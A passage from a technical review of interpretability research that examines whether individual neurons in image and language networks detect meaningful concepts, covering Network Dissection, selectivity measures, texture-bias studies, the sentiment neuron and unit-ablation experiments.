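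They also found that separately trained networks do not learn the same neurons. They matched the neurons of two networks as well as they could, but the match hardly improved in wider networks, and in most cases it was worse than the match between two untrained networks. So some sets of directions work much better than others, but there are many good sets. By contrast, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that how well the neurons of two networks matched depended on the networks' own axes, even when the networks had different designs or were trained on different pictures. This should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Both findings can hold if separately trained networks share some neurons but differ in many others.

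More recently, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) traced the alignment of representations with particular directions to the activation function, using autoencoders in which only that function treated some directions differently from others. However, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found that activations sometimes gather as far as possible from the special directions. A neuron's direction can therefore be special to the network even if no concept lies along it.

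### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put the claim about random directions to a test that did not depend on people looking at top pictures. They combined several labelled image collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, the labels show which pixels belong to the concept. (Labels for scenes and textures apply to whole pictures.)

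For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues set a threshold $T_k$ so high that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all pictures, exceeded it:

$$P(a_k>T_k)=0.005$$

They enlarged the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the region $M_k$ where it exceeded the threshold. They then compared that region with the region $L_c$ labelled as concept $c$, and calculated the intersection over union:

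$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas totalled over many pictures. A perfect match scores 1. They called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, they used the one with the highest score. They measured a whole layer by counting the different concepts that had at least one detector.

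For the main experiment they used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. They applied a random rotation, which replaced the units with 256 random combinations of them, and counted the concepts again. If most directions were as meaningful as neurons, the concepts might change but their number should stay about the same. The number fell by 80%, and with partial rotations it fell further the more they rotated.

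The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this by retraining the later layers. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. This is consistent with the result from Brown and colleagues, who rotated the sums before the activation function, whereas Zhou and colleagues rotated the output after it. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

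One of their examples shows that top pictures can mislead. A random combination of units looked like a consistent head detector in the pictures that activated it most strongly, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did. This helps reconcile the two studies, because Szegedy and colleagues could be right that top pictures look equally coherent for single units and random combinations, even if single units match concepts better overall.

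Godfrey and colleagues later tested whether the activation function was responsible for the AlexNet result. They repeated the rotation experiment on a standard network, ResNet-50, and on two networks with no activation function at the point where they measured the units. In those two, rotation did not reduce the share of units that passed as detectors. So the AlexNet result does not hold for every layer of every network, and where the activation function is missing, random directions seem to pass as detectors as often as neurons do. The training method also matters. Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. They suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its own axes.

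The rotation experiment is convincing evidence against the claim that neurons are no better than random directions, at least for networks like AlexNet. All the weaknesses of the scoring apply equally to the rotated units, which had the same 1,197 concepts to match and the same low cut-off to pass. The 80% may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because it counts distinct concepts, and several rotated units may have passed the cut-off for the same one. The experiment does not show whether neurons are the best directions. A random direction in a layer of 256 units gives each unit a typical weight of about one sixteenth, so it dilutes whatever any single unit tracks. A carefully chosen combination of a few units might match a concept better than any neuron does, and Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to be spread over several units.

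It is much less clear how good the individual detectors are. Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of the total area of the pictures, the same share as the unit's marked regions. An overlap score of 0.04 then means that about 8% of the marked area belongs to the concept, and that the unit marks about 8% of the concept. This is still far better than chance, which would give about 0.0025, but few people would ordinarily call such a unit a detector. The best units score higher. Zhou and colleagues report scores above 0.25 for buses and aeroplanes in two newer networks, which under the same assumption would mean about 40% on both measures.

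The score is strict in one way. Enlarging a coarse grid blurs the edges, so a unit that fires for the right object can score lower for spilling over its outline. Bau and colleagues said that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports their comparisons between networks and between rotated and unrotated layers, but it doesn't justify the label on any particular unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, later found low selectivity in units that had scored highest for "bus".

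For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements are about what the unit responds to. People labelled one unit "windows", while the automatic label was "chequered". They labelled another "horizontal lines", while the automatic label was "crosswalk". Windows are often chequered and crosswalks consist of lines, so either unit could overlap with both of its labels. To tell whether the first unit responds to windows or to chequered patterns, someone would have to test it on images with only one of the two, such as a chequered tablecloth or a window with a single pane.

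## 2014 to 2020: units called object detectors, measured again

Three years before Network Dissection, some of the same researchers reported object detectors inside an image network in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). They asked people to identify the detectors because they did not yet have a large collection of pictures with every concept labelled. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million pictures into 1,000 kinds of object, and the other to sort 2.4 million pictures into 205 kinds of place, such as offices and streets.

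The second network's training data didn't specify which objects a picture contained, but its answers still depended on them. The team deleted labelled objects from each picture one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The last versions it classified correctly still contained the bed in 87% of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of bookshops.

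### Sixty pictures per unit

Zhou and colleagues investigated what single units did by showing online workers the 60 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated a unit most strongly, cropped to the part that the unit responded to. A worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a material or texture, a surface, a part of an object, an object or a scene. The unit's precision was the share of the 60 pictures that fitted the theme. For example, a "lamp" unit had a precision of 83% if 50 of its pictures showed lamps.

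Zhou and colleagues counted the types of theme using only units with a precision above 75%, which made up about 60% of each layer. Later critics mistook this cut-off for the definition of an object detector. The last convolutional stage of the places network had 256 units, of which 115 did not detect objects. The rest included 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, each detecting a different kind of lamp.

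Sixty pictures out of 200,000 is 0.03%, so this precision describes a unit at an extremely high threshold and does not show its hit rate. The worker also wrote the label after seeing the pictures, then used the same pictures to judge how well it fitted. For some units, Zhou and colleagues also compared the active regions with fully labelled scenes. They reported that many of these units performed very well, but later critics focused on the 60-picture score.

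### AlexNet measured again

In 2020 Gale and colleagues checked how such units respond to everything else. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on objects and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Excluding the misclassified photographs should, if anything, have favoured the units, since they are more likely to have missed something in those. The team sampled 233 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 of the 4,096 in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the one after that (fc7), and calculated several measures for each sampled unit.

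- Precision on the top 60 is the largest share of the unit's 60 strongest photographs that belong to one ImageNet class. The class labels stand in for the workers' judgements.
- Mean selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues had used in their ablation experiments, compares the unit's average activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with its average for all other photographs, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{mean selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

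- Hit rate at perfect precision is the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph from outside the class does.
- Maximum informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whichever class and threshold make the difference largest. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a unit whose firing has nothing to do with any class.
- They also recorded the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately at that threshold.

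Unit 1199 in layer fc6 shows how far these can disagree. Its favourite class is the Monarch butterfly, with 1,241 correctly classified photographs.

| Measure | Unit 1199, for Monarch butterflies |
|---|---|
| Precision on the top 60 | 98% (59 of 60) |
| Mean selectivity | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Hit rate at the top-60 threshold | 5% (59 of 1,241) |
| Monarchs that leave the unit at exactly zero | 5.8% (72 of 1,241) |

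This unit's activation on butterfly photographs ranges from 0 to its maximum of 95, with an average of 39. It looks like a nearly perfect butterfly detector when judged only by the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, but a threshold set just below those 60 would miss 95% of the butterflies.

No unit in the sample did much better. The highest hit rate at perfect precision was 8%, for a unit in fc7 that also preferred Monarchs. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 97% were Monarchs. No unit responded more strongly to every photograph of one class than to any other photograph. Members of the same team had earlier found units that separated one letter or word perfectly from all the others, in small networks trained to recall lists of words. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that those networks were tiny compared with AlexNet.

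The unit with the best informedness, 0.91, responded to Monarchs too. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above its best threshold showed something else, and that this figure was at least 96% for every unit. They call it a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of firing photographs that are wrong, or one minus precision. The false-alarm rate as defined earlier, the share of non-butterflies that make the unit fire, cannot be more than 9% here, because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%. (Nine per cent of 720,295 other photographs is about 65,000, against at most 1,241 butterflies. That makes 98% of the firing photographs wrong, so "over 99%" looks slightly too high.)

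### Why the measures disagree

A false-alarm rate below 9% and a failure rate of 98% can describe the same unit because each class is so rare. Let $h$ be the hit rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of photographs that belong to the class. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

In a collection of 1,000 classes with 1,000 photographs each, a unit with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would fire for 900 photographs of its own class and 49,950 of the other 999,000. Its precision would be 900 out of 50,850, or about 1.8%. To reach 50% precision at the same hit rate, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

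So low precision at the threshold that maximizes informedness is partly a result of having 1,000 classes. How much it counts against the unit depends on how the unit is used. Someone who takes any activation above the threshold to mean "butterfly" will nearly always be wrong. But the signal is still useful to later layers, which combine evidence from thousands of units, because it raises the probability of a butterfly eighteenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 56.

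Mean selectivity fails in a different way. Suppose a unit fires at 10 for a tenth of a class and stays at zero for the rest, so that its average for the class is 1. If it averages 0.05 on all other photographs, its score is

$$\frac{1-0.05}{1+0.05}\approx 0.90$$

Despite this apparently excellent result, the unit misses 90% of the class. The measure especially overrates units that are usually inactive, because their average response outside any class is close to zero and a few strong responses can produce a high score. Unit 1199, for example, stayed at zero for nearly 600,000 photographs.

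Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues sampled in AlexNet's fc7 layer, 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit had a mean selectivity of 0.94, although only 11 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly came from the same class. Another scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest photographs was the orangutan. Across all the units, mean selectivity correlated at 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with maximum informedness. Researchers who use different measures to find the most selective units will therefore mostly choose different units.

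### What people saw in generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualization, which Le and colleagues had used as evidence for their face unit. For each of 3,299 units, they used a method that keeps images fairly realistic to generate 100 images that strongly activated the unit. At least five people looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

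| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of people saw a common object | Of those, answers that matched the class of the unit's strongest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95% |

The output layer is a check on the method, because training assigns each of its units to one class, and people usually recognised that class in the images. For hidden units, they rarely agreed that the images showed an object, and when they did, it usually wasn't what the unit's strongest photograph showed. For one convolutional unit, everyone saw "dogs" in the images and the strongest photograph did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was the computer monitor.

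People were instructed to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a perfect detector of stripes would have failed. These figures are therefore not estimates of how many units are meaningful.

### The bus units

AlexNet was eight years old by then, so Gale and colleagues turned to two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested the units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses).

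| Network and training pictures | "Bus" units | Highest overlap score | Buses among that unit's top 100 | Most buses in any bus unit's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, places | 7 | 0.15 (two units) | 45 and 53 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, places | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |

On average, all 49 units responded more strongly to buses than to other things. Almost every bus activated them, but so did between 22% and 97% of the other photographs. Since only 3 photographs in 1,000 showed a bus, 58 buses in the top 100 is still almost 200 times what chance would give. These units carry information about buses, but few people would call them bus detectors after seeing what else activates them.

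The most telling result in the table is the zero, which means that none of the hundred photographs that activated this unit most strongly contained a bus. Yet the unit had the best overlap with labelled buses of any unit in its network, and its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other photographs (72.5 against 22.8). The unit responds to a feature that is fairly strong in photographs of buses but stronger in photographs of something else.

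### Maybe they detect something smaller

Defenders of such units can reasonably reply that ImageNet's classes may be the wrong things to test for. A unit might detect a part, such as a wheel, or a visual property, such as an orange-and-black pattern. Zhou and colleagues had allowed for this by letting their workers label a unit with a part or a texture, and the network trained on objects had more units for parts than the one trained on places.

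Suppose a unit detects wheels perfectly, and wheels appear in every photograph of 40 of the 1,000 classes, including buses, and nowhere else. As a bus detector, the unit has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, which gives an informedness of 0.96. Its precision for buses is 2.5%. These figures are similar to those for AlexNet's best units. An imprecise detector of one class would also produce them, so class labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

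Gale and colleagues concede that unit 1199 responds to some unknown features that are weakly correlated with butterflies, and that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. Under one lenient standard they consider, a unit qualifies if, at some threshold, it has more hits than either misses or false alarms.

If this reply is right, the units are meaningful but their names are wrong. When a unit fails as a detector of Monarchs, someone can always claim that it detects something else about them, but that claim is only worth believing once the other feature has been named and tested on new pictures.

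### Texture and local patterns

An orange-and-black pattern is a texture, or close to one. If image networks recognise most things by their textures, or by small patterns that appear with an object, many units named after objects probably respond to those textures or patterns. Four of the sceptical papers that Olah and colleagues cited are relevant to this question.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify pictures well using only small patches. The network, BagNet, divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into small square patches, calculates how strongly each patch supports each of the 1,000 classes, and averages the results. It ignores where the patches were, so five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels,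 the right class was among its first five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With patches of 17 by 17, the figure was 80.5%, which matched AlexNet.

The patches that contributed most to the label "tench", a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up to photograph it. A unit that fired for those fingers would have many tench photographs among its top images, so someone naming the unit from those images could mistake it for a tench detector.

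BagNet's success shows that local patches are sufficient, but ordinary networks might still use more. VGG-16 seems to work much like BagNet. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the pictures into textures, which people found much harder to recognise. When Brendel and Bethge masked several patches more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects. Distant parts of the picture interacted more in deeper networks, such as ResNet-152.

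A small patch can also show part of an object, not just a texture. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, and the eyes and legs of animals mattered too. People can name these parts, so a unit that responded to beaks would be a meaningful feature.

In the elephant-skin experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested texture against shape by combining the outlines of some photographs with the textures of others. They made 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, using only originals that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 82.8% of VGG-16's matched the texture. The preference for texture was weakest in AlexNet, at 57.1%. AlexNet's units had drawn the most attention, and both Zhou's and Gale's teams had examined them.

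Their experiment with repainted training photographs also included BagNets. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, BagNet had the right answer among its first five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way still reached 79%. Repainting evidently removed most of the useful local patterns, and the ordinary network learned to use larger patterns.

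Jo and Bengio's evidence comes from photographs with some frequencies removed. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with coarse waves for broad areas of light and dark and fine ones for sharp detail. Jo and Bengio made one version of each small photograph without the finest waves and another without a random tenth of all the waves. They trained networks on each version and on the originals, then tested them on all three. A 200-layer network trained on the randomly filtered photographs got 5.9% of pictures wrong when the test pictures had the same filtering, and 34.2% wrong when they lacked the finest waves instead. Jo and Bengio's claim that networks learn surface statistics is based on this gap of 28 percentage points.

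Training on all three versions together reduced the gap to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio thought this probably gave the network only a superficial tolerance for the filters, and that a new filter might widen the gap again. That may be right, but it makes the test rather one-sided, because they count a large gap as evidence against abstract concepts without counting a small gap as evidence for them.

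The strangest of the four results involves patterns that people cannot see at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

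It is robust if it stays useful when an opponent adds the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, usually changes too small to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Ordinary training favours features that are useful for classification, whether or not they are robust. To show that photographs contain useful features that are not robust, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture almost invisibly so that an existing network put it in another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The only useful thing it could have learned from the "cats" was the almost invisible pattern, so that pattern must also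 occur in real photographs of cats.

A unit could respond to both such a pattern and ears. The two appear together in ordinary photographs, so neither the top 60 pictures nor a hit rate over all 721,536 pictures would reveal that the unit responds to the pattern.

### A challenge to the texture finding

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the best-known of these results, the elephant-skin experiment. They object that the texture in its pictures often included colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, when two cues conflict, a network may favour one because it is more prominent, so its choice isn't a measure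 of how badly it would do without that cue.

They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that mostly keeps edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid to break up the parts as well.

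| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Outline broken up (3 by 3) | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Parts broken up (6 by 6) | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour removed | near 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The second claim is hard to dispute, since Geirhos and colleagues had themselves changed the bias by changing the training pictures.

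The comparison between rows is weaker because the treatments were not equally strong. On the team's scale, where an untouched picture scores 1, smoothed pictures scored 0.52 for texture, while pictures shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid scored only 0.18 for shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet, which the team lists as a limitation. Comparing columns is safer, since people and networks saw the same pictures. With texture reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost almost none. The network seems to need texture more than people do, even if it needs local shape more than texture.

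"Local shape" is an encouraging answer for the question about units. The squares in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them cuts through things like eyes, beaks and wheels. Zhou and colleagues had covered small spots of the picture one after another to measure which area actually affected a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional stage, and found that it was about 70 pixels across on average. Such units are well suited to detecting parts, although this alone doesn't show that any of them does.

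### From a whole network to one unit

All of these experiments measure a network's final answer, which adds up the outputs of many units. A layer might have one unit for cats' ears and one for elephant skin. On the cat with elephant skin, the ear unit might fire at 4 and the skin unit at 6. If both have the same weight in the sum, the network's answer is "elephant". The experiment records a decision based on texture, even though the ear unit responded to the ears. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found something similar in real networks. The deeper layers contained information about shape, but the networks did not consistently use it to classify images.

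The inference also fails in the other direction. A network could always classify images by shape and still represent a cat's shape across hundreds of units, none of which a person could label with a concept.

The texture experiments do provide a good supply of test pictures. Researchers could show unit 1199 a cushion with the wing pattern of a Monarch, a Monarch's outline filled with plain grey, and a photograph of a Monarch cut into shuffled squares. If it fires for the cushion and the shuffled squares but not for the grey outline, "orange-and-black pattern" is a better name for it than "Monarch butterfly". Olah and colleagues believe that a unit in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads, and they suggest testing it with heads produced from a three-dimensional model and seen from different angles.

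## 2017 to 2020: the sentiment neuron and the removal of selective units

The best-known meaningful unit outside image recognition comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of the network's 4,096 units could, on its own, sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.3% accuracy.

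### How the unit came to light

The network was a type of LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text from left to right and keeps a list of numbers, one per unit, as its memory. After each character it updates all 4,096 numbers, and each new value depends partly on the old values of the other units.

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether this memory was useful for judging sentiment. They let the network read a whole review, took the 4,096 final values and trained a simple classifier on them, which gives each unit a weight:

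$$P(\text{favourable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_{4096}a_{4096}+b)}}$$

They trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The penalty helped most when there were few labelled reviews, which suggested that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. When they checked each unit's contribution, they found that one contributed noticeably more than the others.

On full-length IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

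That doesn't follow, because the comparison shows only that the other 4,095 units add little to the sentiment neuron. It doesn't show how well they would do without it. Similarly, a second thermometer on the same wall adds little to the first, even when both work.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. With the unit at 1, the five samples they printed were favourable reviews of products such as a hammock and a pair of trousers. With the unit at −1, the samples were complaints about a blank package or a broken product, although one opened with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suspected that such lapses occurred because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

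Changing the unit changed what the network wrote, which is better evidence that the network uses the unit than any accuracy figure. But the paper did not report how many of the generated reviews were favourable, or the effect of holding other units at fixed values in the same way. So the test doesn't show how strong the effect is, or whether it is specific to this unit.

### The classifier without the sentiment neuron

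In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the sentiment neuron. Using the network that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained the same kind of classifier on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the units except the sentiment neuron. They repeated this for four collections of reviews. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR contain short extracts from film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

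| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points without it, a difference of about two sentences in a test set of roughly 2,000. That is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that the unit hinders the classifier on SST.

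They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about 24 of these sets would have included the sentiment neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. A few other single units also came close to its accuracy.

The comparison with 100 random units is weaker evidence against the sentiment neuron than it seems. If each of 100 units pointed to the right answer only 57% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, although no one would call any of these units a sentiment neuron. (The mistakes of real units are not independent, so each would have to be right somewhat more than 57% of the time.) The fact that a weighted sum of 100 units beats one unit shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the layer, but it is little evidence about what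 the one unit tracks.

Donnelly and Roegiest refuted the claim that the network stores nearly all its information about sentiment in one unit, but not the claim that the unit follows sentiment, which some of their results support. The unit alone classified 84.5% to 91.5% of reviews correctly. A strongly predictive unit appeared again when they trained a new copy of the network from scratch, as it had in a copy trained by Nvidia, so the pattern was not an accident of one training run. In both copies, the unit's value fell for favourable reviews instead of rising.

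Deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs also did not test whether the network needs it, because the unit was still in the network. As the network read each review, it could pass the unit's value to the other 4,095 units after every character, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from that unit. A better test would fix the unit at one value inside the network and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting words such as "disappointed".

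### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the sentiment neuron's final values depended too much on the last words of a review. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered accuracy to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra positive words lowered it to 50.30%.

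Averaging each unit's values over the whole text gave much more stable results. The classifier then scored 88.03% on ordinary SST sentences, almost four points lower than without averaging, and 89.13% with "Wonderful" at the end.

These classifiers used all 4,096 units, so the collapse concerns the network's final state as a whole. It may not count against the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as an "online estimate of the local sentiment", and they thought the network concentrated on the last few sentences of a long review. A running estimate should jump when the word "Wonderful" arrives, so it is a mistake to treat its last value as a measure of the whole review's sentiment.

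A unit that only kept a running count of pleasant and unpleasant words would also jump, however, so appending words can't show whether the neuron tracks sentiment or counts words. The classifiers' mistakes on ordinary reviews are more informative. Donnelly and Roegiest found that 30% to 40% of the mistakes were the same whether the classifiers used final values or averages, and the misclassified reviews they looked at tended to express an opinion without obvious words for it. One imagined Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender. The network's classification of sentiment therefore seems to depend more on wording than a person's does.

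### Sentiment as a direction in later models

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues later removed sentiment from inside other networks. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), they studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with a newer design called the transformer. They looked at the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect sentiment to correspond to a single entry in the list.

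They fed the models sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. One of their methods found a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activations for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Four other methods gave similar directions. Similarity between pairs of the five directions ranged from 73% to 99%, where identical directions score 100% and unrelated ones score close to zero. As expected, none of the directions was concentrated in a few entries.

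The direction reflects context as well as individual words. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" is negative in GPT-2's first layers and positive in later ones, after the model has combined it with "never". Across 27 sentences with similar negations, the value changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

For the ablation test, the researchers fixed the model's activation along the sentiment direction at its average value, at every word and layer. They used SST sentences that a Pythia model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a similar test on IMDB reviews, in which accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

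Deleting the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs had lowered its score on IMDB by half a point, compared with a drop of 43 points here. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models differed and so did the methods. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier on the remaining units, so it could learn to rely on them instead. Tigges and colleagues left the model as it was, and they used a method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the model's answer. In a related test, they swapped the value along a direction between favourable and unfavourable phrases. This flipped the model's answer for 53.5% of SST phrases when they used the direction from that search, compared with 12% to 17% for directions found by simpler methods. The sentiment direction may therefore be several related directions, and Tigges and colleagues suspected that it could be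 split into more specific ones.

### Carrying information and being needed

A unit carries information about sentiment if someone can work out the sentiment from its activation. A network depends on the unit if removing it makes the network worse at something. The sentiment neuron clearly carries information about sentiment, but nobody in this exchange tested whether the network depends on it.

Neither property implies the other. A unit with copies elsewhere carries information without being needed. In the other direction, imagine a unit whose activation is 5 for every input. It carries no information at all, yet later layers have adjusted to receiving that 5, and setting it to zero could disrupt them badly. (Fixing it at its average would change nothing.)

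Duplicate units may explain some of the conflicting results about selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units but some benefit when they removed many units in succession.

### Removing selective units from image networks

Morcos and colleagues asked in 2018 whether selective units matter more than others, and their study is the main reason many researchers came to doubt that they do. They used three networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated its mean selectivity for the class that activated it most, removed the unit, and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

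They then calculated the rank correlation between selectivity and importance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more selective of any two units was always the more important one, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10, then, less selective units tended to matter more, although this came almost entirely from the early layers. In later layers, where people usually look for object detectors, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

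Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had to memorise pictures with randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on single units therefore seemed to be a sign of poor learning. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers.

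Chen, Ding and colleagues came to a similar view in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019). They measured how independent each unit is of the others in its layer, which requires no class labels. Interpretable units scored high on independence but were not critical to the network's performance on new data.

### How overall accuracy hides damage to one class

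Some of the people behind Network Dissection replied within months. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but objected to the use of overall accuracy. When every class has the same number of test pictures, overall accuracy is the average over classes, so the drop caused by removing a unit is

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c$$

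where $C$ is the number of classes and $\Delta_c$ is the drop for class $c$. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. If removing a unit costs one class 50 percentage points and leaves the other 364 alone, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. If removing another unit costs every class a single point, overall accuracy falls by a full point. By this standard the second unit is seven times as important as the first, although no one would notice its absence in any particular class.

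A selective unit is likely to be of the first kind, so overall accuracy underrates exactly those units whose importance is in question.

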